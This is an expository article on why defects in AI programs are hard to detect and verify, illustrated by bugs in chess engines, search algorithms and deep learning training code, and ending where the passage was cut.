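# Software defects in AI systems and the difficulty of verifying them

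## What counts as a defect in an AI program

A software defect, or bug, is a flaw in a program's code, configuration or data handling that makes the program depart from what its makers meant it to do. Artificial intelligence (AI) programs have defects like any other software, and these cause some of their bad results, rather than any limit of the underlying method. Such defects are unusually hard to notice because programmers use AI for problems whose right answers are hard to work out beforehand. A flawed program often keeps running and gives reasonable-looking answers that are slightly worse than they should be. An auditor can check a payroll program's addition by redoing the sum, but if a typing mistake makes a chess program undervalue bishops, the program plays slightly worse and an opponent who beats it cannot tell that the mistake was the cause.

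Verification means showing that a program does what it should, using methods that range from test cases to mathematical proof. All of these methods need a specification, which is a statement of what the program must do that is exact enough to judge its output by. AI programs are hard to verify largely because they have no specification, or have one that covers only part of the program.

### Search programs and learned programs

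A heuristic search program looks through possible moves, guided by estimates of which are promising. In a chess engine, the states are positions, and legal moves lead from one to another. White has 20 legal moves at the start and Black has 20 replies, giving 400 continuations after one move each, and the number soon becomes too large for any computer to search. The engine therefore looks ahead a limited distance and applies an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is, usually in pawns. It then works backwards from these estimates to the current position, taking the highest value where it is to move and the lowest where its opponent is.

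Pruning lets a chess engine skip most of its search. Suppose the engine has found that move A leaves it one pawn ahead. It turns to move B, and the first reply it examines leaves it two pawns behind. B can be worth no more than that, so the engine skips the other replies. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the value of the chosen move. Null-move pruning is riskier. The engine simulates passing its turn, and if its position still looks good enough after a shallower search, it assumes that some real move would do at least as well and stops searching. The assumption fails in positions where every available move worsens the engine's position. Engines also store results for positions already searched in a transposition table and reuse them when the same position comes up through a different sequence of moves.

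Planners and route-finders search in a similar way, but without an opponent. A common method always extends the partial plan with the smallest g + h, where g is the cost so far and h estimates the remaining cost. If h never exceeds the true remaining cost (an admissible heuristic), the method can guarantee a lowest-cost plan. Solvers similarly search for values that satisfy a set of logical constraints.

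A deep learning system gets its behaviour by another road. A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers collect examples, such as pictures with their labels, and choose a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the wanted one. For a classifier the usual loss on one picture is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the right label: zero when p is 1, and larger as p falls. The training program computes the gradient, which gives for each weight w the rate at which the loss L changes as w changes, and then takes a small step downhill:

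w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The developer sets the learning rate η and the number of epochs, or passes through the data. A framework, which is a shared library such as PyTorch, almost always derives the gradient calculation. A compiler turns the operations into instructions for graphics processors, and after training, separate serving software runs the network to answer users' requests. The source code therefore contains only part of the decision logic. The training phase and the structure of the model determine the rest, as *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) pointed out.

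Many programs combine handwritten code with learned functions. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, version 16 of the chess engine Stockfish, released in June 2023, dropped its handwritten evaluation for neural networks, so an ordinary search now uses a learned function to evaluate positions.

### Defect, error and failure

Engineers of dependable systems, such as aircraft controls, have a standard vocabulary for how a flaw becomes a mishap. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three terms. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. Faults include software defects, broken hardware and hostile input. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the service users receive departs from correct service. A fault is dormant until it produces an error.

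A chess engine might contain a line of code that stores a score with the wrong sign when a player has just lost the right to castle. The line is a defect from the day someone writes it, but it lies dormant until such a position arises. The engine then stores a wrong number in its transposition table, which is an error. The engine may overwrite the entry before reading it, or it may read the entry and still pick the right move because that move was far better than the rest. Avižienis and colleagues accounted for both possibilities. The wrong part of the state may never matter, and redundancy may absorb the error, even if nobody planned that redundancy. AI programs have plenty of unplanned redundancy, since a search compares thousands of lines of play and a network sums the contributions of many weights, and this is a large part of why their defects survive.

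The outward signs of a defect can be faint. On 1 January 2026, Stockfish's developers corrected a missing initialization that was "seemingly resulting in side effects", according to the developer's note reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260101-1451* (2026). The note also carries the label "No functional change", which Stockfish developers give to patches that do not change the engine's standard benchmark search.

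One event can also be both a failure and a fault, depending on where one draws the boundary of the system. If a framework returns a wrong gradient, the framework has failed, and the wrong gradient is an external fault for the training program that called it. In the 2004 vocabulary, a "silent failure" means that a system delivers nothing at all. A silent defect in an AI program instead gives wrong results without a crash or an error message, and the failure it causes is closer to what Avižienis and colleagues called an unsignaled failure.

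### Wrong specification, weak algorithm, wrong code

A program can fail because of its algorithm, its code, or its specification. A chess engine that looks one move ahead and counts the pieces will lose to any club player, however carefully it was written, because it needs a better algorithm. Another engine may have an excellent algorithm but a mistake in the code that implements it, and improving its evaluation function would only hide the mistake. The algorithm and code can also both be correct while the specification asks for the wrong thing or leaves something out. *Spec bugs* (2025), a set of slides from Foretellix, a company that sells testing tools for autonomous machines, gives the example of a stationary delivery robot that blocked a woman in a wheelchair.

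The textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) explains the difference between verification and validation using a function that returns the date after a given date. Verification checks the code against its specification, which here requires the Gregorian calendar. Validation checks whether the specification or the product meets the customer's need. If the customer wanted the Hebrew calendar, the function passes verification but is useless. Nobody would accept software of this kind if it got only 99 per cent of dates right. A single wrong date is a bug, even if the developers decide not to fix it.

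People often notice a missing requirement only when somebody suffers from it. Avižienis and colleagues therefore judged failure by the system's purpose rather than its written description, and accepted that as a result failures "can be subjective and disputable".

Chess programmers disagree about what counts as a bug. In February 2020, hgm and bob argued about it with several others in the TalkChess forum thread *hash collisions*, after a disagreement about collisions, in which an engine mistakes one stored position for another. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty and posts as bob, counted as bugs any misbehaviour, such as a crash or an illegal move; anything that unintentionally affects performance; and any code that does not do exactly what he intended, even if it causes no measurable harm in 100 million games. He recalled a program at a 1976 tournament that pushed a pawn to the last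 rank and did not promote it. The opponent's program treated the pawn as a queen, and play went on. Christopher Whittington, who had sold chess programs commercially, took the opposite view, that anything the customer calls a bug is a bug.

Whittington also argued that chess is small and bounded enough for a program to have no bugs. Later in hgm and bob's thread, Hyatt answered that Crafty's search alone has 523 if-statements, which he took to mean some 2^523 paths to test. This estimate is crude because many of those combinations can never occur. But Whittington's argument holds best for the rules of chess, which specify legal moves completely and exactly but don't specify what a search should return when it stops before the end of the game.

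### Cases where the verdict depends on the specification

A narrow specification is more useful than a broad one for finding defects. Suppose a chess engine gives away a bishop because its evaluation overrates attacks on the king. The engine has met the specification "return the best move by this evaluation, looking eight moves ahead", so the fault is in the algorithm. It has failed the broader specification "play the best move in the position", but nearly every engine fails that in nearly every game, and the programmer can't tell from the failure which line to change.

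Whether a behaviour counts as a defect can also depend on what the customer requires. Whittington described play-testers who turned every piece into a queen and asked the program for a move. The search took too long, the publisher called it a bug, and he fixed it. Hyatt described almost the same behaviour in Crafty. With nine queens on each side, its first ordering of the moves might take over a minute, and it would lose a fast game on time. He thought this was probably a bug but did not intend to fix it, because the position "won't ever occur in a real game".

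Known shortcuts are harder to classify. Users of null-move pruning know that it is sometimes wrong. Parallel search, which divides the work among processors, makes results depend on which processor finishes first. Hyatt ran Crafty twice on one position to the same depth and got the same move, but the scores were −1.91 and −1.85, and the expected play differed from the third half-move on. He conceded that every parallel engine has a bug if the specification requires n processors to return the single-processor result in one nth of the time. He called the bug acceptable, since fixing it would ruin the speed, and thought it reasonable to rewrite the specification. Avižienis and colleagues would classify a shortcut that turns out badly as a deliberate, nonmalicious fault. Such faults generally result from trade-offs, and people often recognise them as faults only after something has gone wrong.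 Rewriting the specification is fair if the author states beforehand what the shortcut may get wrong, because no program could fail a specification that is amended after each complaint.

A specification also includes assumptions about the machine. Hyatt gave the example of parallel code that ran flawlessly for years and then broke on newer processors, which no longer wrote to memory in the order the program gave. He considered this a bug in the code, whatever the cause. Whittington disagreed, comparing it to taking his British car to France, where the steering wheel was on the wrong side. Whittington has the stronger case if the old order of writes was a documented guarantee of the hardware, and Hyatt does if the programmer had merely got used to it.

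Some mistakes appear to improve a program. *Good bugs* (ZirconiumX, 2014) describes one in a modified version of the small engine Sunfish. To make the engine try the move from its transposition table first, the programmer gave that move a bonus of ten pawns, forgetting that the function that ranked moves also computed the evaluation. As a result, the engine scored itself about ten pawns ahead after a single move by White. It also searched two half-moves deeper than the corrected version, and it reached depth five after examining 7,890 positions, compared with 22,082 for the corrected version. The mistake was plainly a defect by the programmer's intention, even though it increased search depth. Its effect on playing strength was unknown because the engine could not manage its clock well enough to finish test games. One reply noted that an evaluation that always returns zero also gains a couple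 of half-moves. Hyatt advised keeping neither version until the programmer understood the difference.

Sometimes correcting a mistake does make an engine weaker. In *have you ever accepted a change knowing it's an ELO loss?*, Marcel Vanthoor was about to accept a lower Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) to fix a mistake in the transposition table of his engine Rustic. Another programmer in the discussion thought bugs should always be fixed, even when the fix lowers Elo, because the cleaner engine will be stronger in the long run. That is probably a good bet, but it depends on future work on the code, and a team that judges every change only by match results will keep the mistake.

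### Is a wrong prediction a bug?

DeepMind's *Robust and verified AI* defines a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification, meaning its intended functionality. By this definition, a network intended to label pictures correctly has a bug if it labels a cat "dog", even if every line of its code is right. Kästner advises against the term "model bug" altogether. Developers use machine learning because they cannot write rules that fix the right output for every input, so they have no specification against which to verify a single prediction. They can only validate the model by asking whether it fits its purpose well enough, and a model that is right 90 per cent of the time may fit it well. He also suggests that one can regard the learned model itself as the specification, derived from data much as an analyst derives requirements from interviews.

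For a single prediction, Kästner's usage is more workable, because under DeepMind's practically every network in use is buggy and the word no longer identifies anything to repair. But a team that follows his advice and expects wrong predictions may dismiss a drop in accuracy caused by a mistake in the image-resizing code. That code and the gradient calculation both have exact specifications, and only the learned function lacks one. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) strikes about the right balance. It treats a misclassification as not necessarily the sign of a bug, and traces the bugs that do exist to the program, the framework or the data.

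An AI program can be defective because of its data even when its code is correct. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) recounts that, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, developers of detectors for chest scans took their healthy comparison group from a common dataset of children's scans. The resulting classifiers distinguished adults from children. No single wrong diagnosis would have revealed this, and a test on scans from the same two sources could have produced excellent results.

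Researchers who collect deep learning faults use a broader definition. *TopoMap* (2025) adopts the one from Humbatova and colleagues, which requires an inadequacy for the task that results from a human mistake in development or training. A mistake is easy to identify when someone has mixed up two columns of data, but much harder when someone has picked a poor learning rate. Yet *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) lists benchmark faults of this kind, including an 11-layer network with 172 training examples whose only recorded fault is "Suboptimal learning rate". A learning rate of 0.1, for example, is a defect if the developer meant to type 0.001, but a weak design if the developer intended 0.1 and a smaller value would have worked better. The two programs are identical, so only a record of the developer's intention could distinguish them.

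Developers can specify some properties of a learned function. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* gives a rule for a bank's credit model: if it refuses someone a loan, it should still refuse when that person's income falls. Testers can use this rule to find inconsistent decisions without knowing who deserves a loan, but a model that refuses everybody also satisfies it. *Developing AI Products Part 3* recommends a statistical specification, which sets the acceptable operating conditions and the level of performance required under them. If the target is 95 per cent accuracy, a score of 91 per cent violates the specification, but the one mislabelled cat does not. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021) reported that good results on examples held out from training often fail to guarantee well-defined behaviour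 in use, and that this behaviour can vary even between training runs. Two networks trained with the same code and data may both reach the target but disagree about a patient, without either violating its specification.

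## How errors arise in heuristic search programs

A program designed to find the shortest route has an exact specification for every answer, unlike a picture classifier, but its defects can still go unnoticed. For example, a map might have a start S, a goal, and two places between them, A and B. The distance from S to A is 1, and from A to the goal is 3. The distance from S to B is 2, and from B to the goal is 1, so the shortest route goes through B and has length 3.

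The standard program for this job is A* ("A star"), the g + h method described earlier. It keeps partial routes in a list and stops when the next one it takes out ends at the goal. The true remaining cost is 3 from A and 1 from B. Suppose the programmer enters 3 for A, copies the line for B, and forgets to change the number.

| | h(B) = 1, as intended | h(B) = 3, as coded |
|---|---|---|
| g + h after leaving S | A: 1 + 3 = 4; B: 2 + 1 = 3 | A: 1 + 3 = 4; B: 2 + 3 = 5 |
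| Place extended next | B, reaching the goal at cost 3 | A, reaching the goal at cost 4 |
| List afterwards | goal 3, A 4 | goal 4, B 5 |
| Route returned | through B, cost 3 | through A, cost 4 |

The faulty program doesn't crash, and it returns a real route with its cost added up correctly. It would pass a test that checks whether every road on the route exists. Someone can detect the failure only if they know that a route of cost 3 exists. That is easy to find out on this map, but on a map with a million junctions it would take a second program that worked correctly.

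Such a mistake also does limited damage, which makes it harder to notice. If no estimate exceeds the true remaining cost by more than some amount ε, A* returns a route that costs at most ε more than the cheapest. Call the cheapest cost C* and the cost of the returned route C. When the program takes the finished route from its list, the list still contains some part n of a cheapest route, with g(n) + h(n) ≤ C* + ε. The program always takes the entry with the lowest g + h, so C ≤ g(n) + h(n) ≤ C* + ε. In the example, ε is 2 and the returned route costs 1 more than the cheapest. If the programmer had typed 2 for B, the two places would have tied at 4, and whether the program returned the right route would have depended on how it breaks ties.

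A mistake in the search itself can produce a wrong answer even when the estimates are correct. Suppose h is 0 everywhere, which is admissible, and the programmer has written the search to stop as soon as any route reaches the goal. The program extends A first because its cost so far is 1, reaches the goal at cost 4, and stops. A correct version would have put that route on the list, extended B, and found the lower-cost route.

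### Bounds, clocks and comparisons

Chess engines have more room for such mistakes because they reuse their own results. In alpha-beta search, the engine carries two numbers from position to position. Alpha is the score that the side to move can already secure by playing differently, and beta is the score at which the opponent would avoid the position. If a position's value falls outside these limits, the search usually establishes only an upper or lower bound on it, which is all the search requires.

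Each entry in the transposition table therefore needs a label showing whether its score is exact, an upper bound or a lower bound. The comments in *hash.c*, from the Linux distribution Debian's copy of Hyatt's Crafty, list this label along with a 64-bit signature that identifies the position, the score, the depth of the search behind it, and the best move found.

The earlier pruning example shows what happens when the label is wrong. Move A left the engine one pawn ahead, and the first reply to move B left it two pawns behind, so the engine skipped the other replies. Suppose one of the skipped replies wins the engine's queen, so the position after B is really worth −9. The correct entry for that position is "at most −2". If the code labels the score as exact, the error has no immediate effect, because the engine plays A. Later, the engine may reach the same position through a different sequence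 of moves, when all its alternatives lose a rook and score −5. It should then search the position again, because a value of at most −2 could be better or worse than −5. Instead, it treats −2 as the true value and chooses the line that loses its queen.

Time limits cause a similar error. An engine that runs out of time stops partway through searching a position, perhaps after looking at 3 of 30 moves. The search function still has to return a score, often the best so far or zero. If the code stores that score before checking whether time has run out, the entry looks like the result of a full search, and the engine may use it on its next turn.

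Stockfish has recently had errors of this kind in the code that reports scores to users. In multiPV analysis, the engine lists several good moves with a score for each. According to the developer's note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0631* (2026), the code treated the score of every first move except the one under examination as exact. It could therefore omit "at most" or "at least" from the scores of moves it had only partly searched, and from the score of a new best move that emerged when a search was cut short. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260614-0758* (2026) describes further cases that the developers fixed six weeks later. For example, if a user asks for eight moves, a move outside the top eight may have a rough score of "mated in 2" from the previous round, then enter the top eight because another move turns out to be worse. Before the fix, if the search stopped at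 that moment, the engine used the rough score as if it had come from a full search. Neither correction changed the benchmark search.

Confusing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" can be worse. Some engines use a form of alpha-beta that never returns a score below alpha. Suppose move A is worth exactly +1, so alpha is +1. The engine then tries move B, finds a reply that leaves it two pawns behind, and returns +1, meaning "no better than +1". If the code adopts a new best move only when its score is greater than the old one, the engine keeps A. With "greater than or equal to", it switches to B, so it displays the correct score but plays a losing move. The same confusion can also put wrong entries in the table. In this form of search, a result equal to alpha is an upper bound. If the code labels only results strictly below alpha as upper bounds, it never applies the label and stores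 every such bound as an exact score.

Some errors affect only one version of a program. In December 2025, a Stockfish developer added a missing condition to code written for certain processors. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251203-1132* (2025) reports that in one set of test searches, the faulty build examined 218,349,728 positions, while a correct build examined 178,140,156. The usual check had missed the error because the benchmark gave the correct count with its default settings.

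Programmers also mask defects with workarounds that cause new errors. In *Hash table bug*, the engine author zenpawn recalled that his engine had been too optimistic about draws by repetition. The problem disappeared when he turned off the hash table, so he stopped storing draw scores in it, which seemed to work. Much later, he traced a blunder to this change.

It can be hard even to say which line is at fault. Stockfish sometimes kept entries from extremely deep searches that were no use for the current search but prevented cutoffs, so the search grew out of control. In June 2025 the developers added a rule that lowers an entry's recorded depth by one each time a deep entry fails to end a search, which makes the recorded depth deliberately false, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250602-1955* (2025) explains. They removed the rule in December after test matches that included one of 107,006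 games, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251221-1443* (2025). By May 2026 the strongest chess program in the world was having trouble checkmating a lone king with a king and rook, which beginners learn to do in their first weeks, when it could search only a limited number of positions. A participant in the forum thread started by Uski (2026), *Stockfish can now win KRK ending?*, explained that the removal had interacted badly with later changes to the search. The developers put the rule back, and Uski reported that a corrected build found the mate in all 1,000 of his test positions, searching at most ten million positions for each. This checkmate hardly affects match results, because a strong opponent resigns long before it.

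### When search and table are each right

The table can also cause errors even when the code works as intended. An engine treats two positions as the same if the pieces stand on the same squares, the same player is to move, and the rights to castle and capture en passant are the same. In games with rules about repetition, the value of a position may also depend on how the players reached it. Specialists call the resulting errors the graph history interaction problem.

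Kishimoto and Müller's *A General Solution to the Graph History Interaction Problem* (2004) gives a small example of the problem. The first player wants to force a win, and a repeated position counts as a failure. The first player moves at A and can go to B or C. From B, the opponent can go to D, which is lost for the first player, or to E. From C, play runs through F to H, where the opponent's only move is to E. At E, the first player can go to H, or win by going to G.

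The program searches B first. Along the line A, B, E, H, the only continuation returns to E, which has already occurred, so the program stores H as a loss. It then finds that the opponent can answer B with D, so B is lost too. Next it tries C, passes through F to H, and finds the stored loss. Both of the first player's moves appear to lose, so the program marks A as lost. But E has not yet occurred on the path through C, so play can continue from H to E, where the first player wins by moving to G.

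The error comes from combining the search with the table. The search scored the repetition correctly, and the table returned what the search had stored, but the loss at H applied only when H was reached through E.

In this version of the problem, a program can miss a win but never reports a false one. Both errors can occur in Go under the situational super-ko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position. Suppose G is a loss for the first player. A program that reaches H through E finds that the opponent has no legal move and stores H as a win. When it reaches H through C, it reuses that result and wrongly evaluates A, a lost position, as a win.

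Kishimoto and Müller measured how often this happens. They used alpha-beta and df-pn, a method that tries to prove that a win is possible or impossible rather than estimate a score. On 200 checkers positions, df-pn without any protection reported solving 144, but in 18 of those it wrongly concluded that the first player could not get the result he wanted. Alpha-beta made the same mistake in 8 of the 111 positions that both versions of it solved. In Go, all the scores were right, but 2 of 136 proofs by df-pn and 3 of 132 by alpha-beta contained errors.

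Their repair attaches the route to the result. If a proof involved a repetition, the program stores it with a code for the moves m₁, m₂, …, mₖ that led to the position:

code = R[m₁][1] ⊕ R[m₂][2] ⊕ … ⊕ R[mₖ][k]

R is a table of random 64-bit numbers with one entry for each move at each depth, and ⊕ (exclusive or) compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ, so the same moves in another order give a different code. When the program reaches the position by a new route, it replays the old proof to check that it still holds, which takes far less work than finding a new one. If the old proof involved no repetition, the program reuses it without checking.

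The protection required almost no extra search. In Go the program examined 2.5 per cent more positions with alpha-beta and 1.5 per cent fewer with df-pn. In checkers the protected df-pn solved 143 positions, all correctly. Over the 138 positions that every version solved, it caught 87,181 flawed entries, more than 600 per position. Since the unprotected program gave only 18 wrong answers, most flawed entries evidently do not affect the answer.

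Chess programmers had known of the problem for two decades and mostly left it unfixed. *The Graph-History Interaction* (Campbell, 1985) quotes the programmers of the champion program Chess 4.5, who wrote of position history: "This effect is small and we decided to ignore it." Campbell constructed a king-and-pawn ending in which a program could miss a win despite searching deeply enough to find it. The program first examines a line in which White's king returns to a square it has already visited, and stores one of the positions along the way as a draw. When it later reaches that position by the winning route, it retrieves the stored draw and misses the win. However, Campbell found no significant difference on a number of test positions between four versions of a chess program, three of which would have handled this ending. Campbell thought the main protection was iterative deepening, in which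 a program searches one move deep, then two, then three, so that it usually meets a position by a short route before a long one.

He also found a case with no practical remedy. If the program examines the harmless route to a position first, it stores a valid score, but it cannot detect that another route to the same position will later turn one of the continuations into a draw.

The problem eventually led Stockfish to blunder a tournament game, according to the developer's note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200109-1848* (2020). Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Stockfish's table entries do not record this count, and the engine relied on entries from earlier in the count. The developers decided against storing the count because that generally weakens the engine. Instead, they made Stockfish stop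 relying on stored scores once the count reaches about 45 moves, and conceded that this would probably not cover every case.

In Uski's *Graph History Interaction 2 questions*, Hyatt thought the graph history interaction problem could not be solved without ruining the transposition table. Kishimoto and Müller offered a complete solution with negligible overhead, but their guarantee covers only proofs, and only if the program keeps every proved and disproved position in memory. They acknowledged that the estimated scores of unsettled positions might still be wrong. Chess engines spend nearly all their time on such positions, so Hyatt's pessimism is fair for engines, though it is wrong for solvers.

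### Two positions mistaken for one

A table can also return a score that belongs to a different position. Engines identify each position by a signature, usually computed with a scheme named after Albert Zobrist, which assigns a random 64-bit number to each piece on each square and combines the numbers for the current board with XOR. There are 2^64 signatures, while *Bug in Multiple Chess Programs* (Regan, 2007) cites estimates of between 2^136 and 2^154 legal positions. On average, at least 2^72 positions therefore share each signature, which makes collisions possible.

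Many engines save memory by storing only part of each position's signature. The forum thread *Hash collision?* (silentshark, 2019) works out how often this causes errors in Stockfish, which then stored 16 bits and compared each position with three entries. A position that isn't in the table has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching any one entry by accident, so about one such lookup in 21,845 returns the score of a different position. A bigger table doesn't lower this rate, because each lookup in a full table still compares the same number of entries. One programmer who doubted this ran a simulation and found that the rate stayed the same. Another estimated that a modern computer would produce about a thousand false matches a second, and could not imagine that this did no harm.

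Hyatt and Cozzie (2005), in *The Effect of Hash Signature Collisions in a Chess Program*, tested the effect of collisions by causing them deliberately. Hyatt explained in hgm and bob's forum thread that Crafty looked up positions as usual but occasionally accepted an entry whose signature did not match. The false entries were therefore real results from other positions, just as in a natural collision. The experimenters tried one false match in every 10 positions, then one in 100, and so on by factors of ten. Hyatt recalled that one in 10,000 had very little effect and that they could hardly detect any at one in a million. Cozzie repeated the test with his own engine, Zappa, and got similar numbers. Stockfish's rate falls between one in 10,000 and one in a million, roughly where Hyatt saw little harm.

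Hyatt concluded in 2020 that a 32-bit signature is more than good enough. But a participant in silentshark's thread quoted the original article's summary, according to which 32-bit signatures produced wrong moves and scores and 64-bit ones did not. Ed Schröder, the author of the engine Rebel, told Hyatt that his first table had also used 32 bits, which worked well in the middlegame but "went terribly wrong in the late endgame" until he moved to 48 bits.

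Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, explained in the University at Buffalo's *A Tricky Position For Chess Programs* why so many false scores vanish. Suppose White is to move and has three moves, worth 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4 pawns. If a collision changes the −0.4 to −6, White still plays the first move and the position is still worth 0.3. If the collision changes it to +6, the position appears to be worth +6 to White. But Black had to choose to enter this position, and if Black had another move worth 0.4 to White, Black now chooses that one instead. One level up, the error has shrunk from about six pawns to a tenth of a pawn. Regan writes that such errors are usually "minimaxed away" within a few levels. Collisions also matter less because most positions, and so most collisions, lie far from the move the engine has to choose.

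This protection fails when Black has no reasonable alternative to the falsely scored position, so a long series of forced moves can carry the error all the way up. Regan found such a position while analysing the second game of the 2006 world championship match between Veselin Topalov and Vladimir Kramnik. White can give check after check, and Black must find ten difficult moves in a row to survive. In some lines White gives up the queen and ends with a bishop and knight against a bare king, which looks like a lead of 6.5 pawns, but Black's next move regains one of the pieces and secures a draw. White's extra checks can push that move beyond the depth of the search. Regan established to his own satisfaction that the position is drawn and should score about two pawns at most, but with particular table sizes some programs gave White nearly seven.

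Regan's 2007 slides demonstrated the effect with the engine Toga II, whose evaluation changed when he reduced the hash table from 64 to 32 megabytes, and again when he restarted the fifty-move count one move later. He called this "clearly an effect of hash collisions". It is good evidence that the table's contents were determining the score, but a smaller table also loses more of the engine's genuine results, and that alone can change the course of a search. Regan noted that a full investigation would require changing the engine's source code. In other notes at the University at Buffalo, he suspected that such anomalies need several collisions, or many, acting together.

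Regan knew of only one reproducible hash collision that had cost a major program a high-level game. In 2005 Shredder 9.0 blundered a bishop and lost. He could reproduce the blunder only with a tiny, two-megabyte hash table.

Most engine authors care about a collision only if it crashes the program. Hyatt's rule was "no crash, then no problem". A false entry contains a best move from another position, and playing it unchecked can corrupt the board. Hyatt gave the example of castling when it is impossible, which could add an extra king or rook. Crafty therefore checks that a stored move makes sense before trying it. For years it also printed a message whenever the check failed. Since real collisions are rare, frequent messages usually meant that Hyatt had just introduced a bug.

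This rule does not extend to defects in general. Hyatt and Cozzie injected errors at a fixed rate, regardless of the position, so false scores rarely occurred close together. A wrong comparison or a missing label causes the same error whenever the same circumstances arise, often in many neighbouring positions at once, and the alternatives that should absorb the error may then be wrong too. When the search does absorb an error, it also hides the cause from the programmer. In hgm and bob's thread, Hyatt recalled a subtle bug in Crafty that reduced its performance very slightly, which he had never noticed before and found by accident.

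### Deep Blue's 44th move

The best-known bug in a chess program supposedly helped the program. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue played a six-game rematch against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. On move 44 of the first game, it moved a rook for no purpose that Kasparov could see. He concluded that the machine was playing at a higher level than he was, according to Ubergizmo's *This is IBM’s Jeopardy playing robot Watson, not Deep Blue* (2012). Kasparov won that game but lost the match.

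Murray Campbell, who wrote the 1985 paper on position history and later helped build Deep Blue, explained the move fifteen years after the match. He told Nate Silver, who was writing *The Signal and the Noise*, that a bug had caused it. According to The Verge's *Computer glitch may have led to Deep Blue’s historic win over chess*, the program was unable to select a move in the normal way, so it chose one at random. Coldewey's *Glitch may have helped supercomputer beat chess champ in historic match* adds that the engineers had believed the bug was fixed.

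Campbell's account is first-hand, but it is one man's recollection, and later retellings exaggerated it. He said only that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue". TIME's *Did Deep Blue Beat Kasparov Because of a System Glitch?* places the glitch in the second game, which Kasparov lost, and attributes it to the program having too many options and no clear favourite. ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* treats with caution Silver's claim that the move was so bad that Kasparov thought it was good, and reprints an analysis of the game from 1997 so that readers can judge for themselves. Nobody can now establish how much the move affected Kasparov's later play. If Campbell remembered correctly, though, the strongest player in the world mistook the output of a defect for deep strategy.

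### Playing a game and solving it

A chess engine can play well despite most of these errors because it needs only a good move, it gets another chance on the next turn, and its opponent also makes mistakes. Regan wrote in the University at Buffalo's *Computer Chess* that a bad table entry "causes no more disaster than losing one game". Skipping a safeguard to make the engine faster is usually sensible.

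To prove a win, a program that claims to solve a game must find a winning move at each position where the first player is to move, and then deal with every reply the opponent has. The proof depends on all of these positions, and Kishimoto and Müller warned that even one flawed entry can lead to a completely wrong solution. In their Go experiments, the errors happened not to change the minimax score, but five of the proofs were invalid. In the checkers positions, the errors made the final result wrong.

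Error rates that are harmless when a program plays a game may matter when it tries to solve one. At one false match per million positions, a rate whose effect Hyatt and Cozzie could barely detect, a solver that examined a billion positions would accept about a thousand false results. Perhaps none of them would affect the solution, but the solver's output would not show whether any had.

The output of the route-finder from the start of this section includes both kinds of claim. Anyone can follow the roads to confirm that the route through A exists and has a cost of 4. The claim that no lower-cost route exists depends on every estimate and comparison in the program, unless the program also outputs evidence that a separate checker can examine.

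## How errors arise in deep learning code and why they stay silent

A deep learning program repeats one short loop, often millions of times. It takes a batch of examples, computes the network's outputs, the loss and the gradients, and passes the gradients to the optimizer, which changes the weights. Most of these operations have exact specifications. But a mistake in the loop affects the weights, and the next pass starts from those weights, so by the end of training the mistake has shaped the whole network.

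### What common mistakes do to training

PyTorch adds each new gradient to the stored total until the program resets that total to zero. Programmers sometimes want this, but the reset is easy to forget, and *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes that mistake in its collection of silent training errors. For example, in a network with a single weight w and a loss of ½w², the gradient is w and the best value is 0. Starting from w = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, the correct program multiplies w by 0.9 at every step and reaches 0.66 after four steps and 0.35 after ten. Without the reset, each step uses the sum of all the gradients so far. The weight drops to 0.14 after four steps, which looks like faster learning, then overshoots to −0.99 after ten and keeps swinging between about +1 and −1. A real network has many weights swinging at different rates, and the result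 looks like noise.

A framework can make the same mistake. DeepSpeed, a Microsoft library for training across many processors, skipped the reset in one of its modes until Tanaka's *Fix bf16 gradient norm divergence with ZeRO stage 0* corrected the bug.

Another common mistake is to shuffle the inputs and the labels separately, so that each input gets another input's label. Suppose 90 per cent of the scans in a medical dataset are healthy. A network that starts by giving both answers a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. It can learn nothing about illness from the scrambled labels, but it can learn to give "healthy" a probability of 0.9 every time, which lowers the loss to 0.33 and gets 90 per cent of the answers right. It will also get 90 per cent right on new, correctly labelled scans if the proportion of healthy patients is the same. A large network can also memorise the scrambled labels,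 which brings the training loss close to zero.

Array libraries cause a different problem by stretching arrays of mismatched shape until their shapes match. Suppose a network predicts the prices of two houses whose true prices are 1 and 3, and the program subtracts the true prices from the predictions. If the predictions are in a column and the true prices in a row, the library stretches both into a two-by-two table and subtracts every true price from every prediction. Perfect predictions then give differences of 0, −2, 2 and 0, and a mean squared error of 2. Predicting 2 for both houses gives four differences of 1 or −1, and a mean squared error of 1. Training therefore pushes the network towards predicting the average price for every house, and the loss falls as the predictions approach that average.

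Dropout is a training technique that sets some of the network's internal values to zero at random and scales up the rest, so that the network does not rely on any one of them. The program has to switch it off before using the network. Suppose an output is the sum of two internal values, 3 and −2, and a positive total means "yes". With dropout off, the total is 1. With dropout still on at a rate of one half, the total is 2, 6, −4 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 1, but a quarter of the time the answer is clearly wrong. The developer may conclude that the network is weak and start redesigning it, even though the weights are fine. The opposite mistake is to switch dropout off for a progress check and forget to switch it back on, so the rest of the training runs without it.

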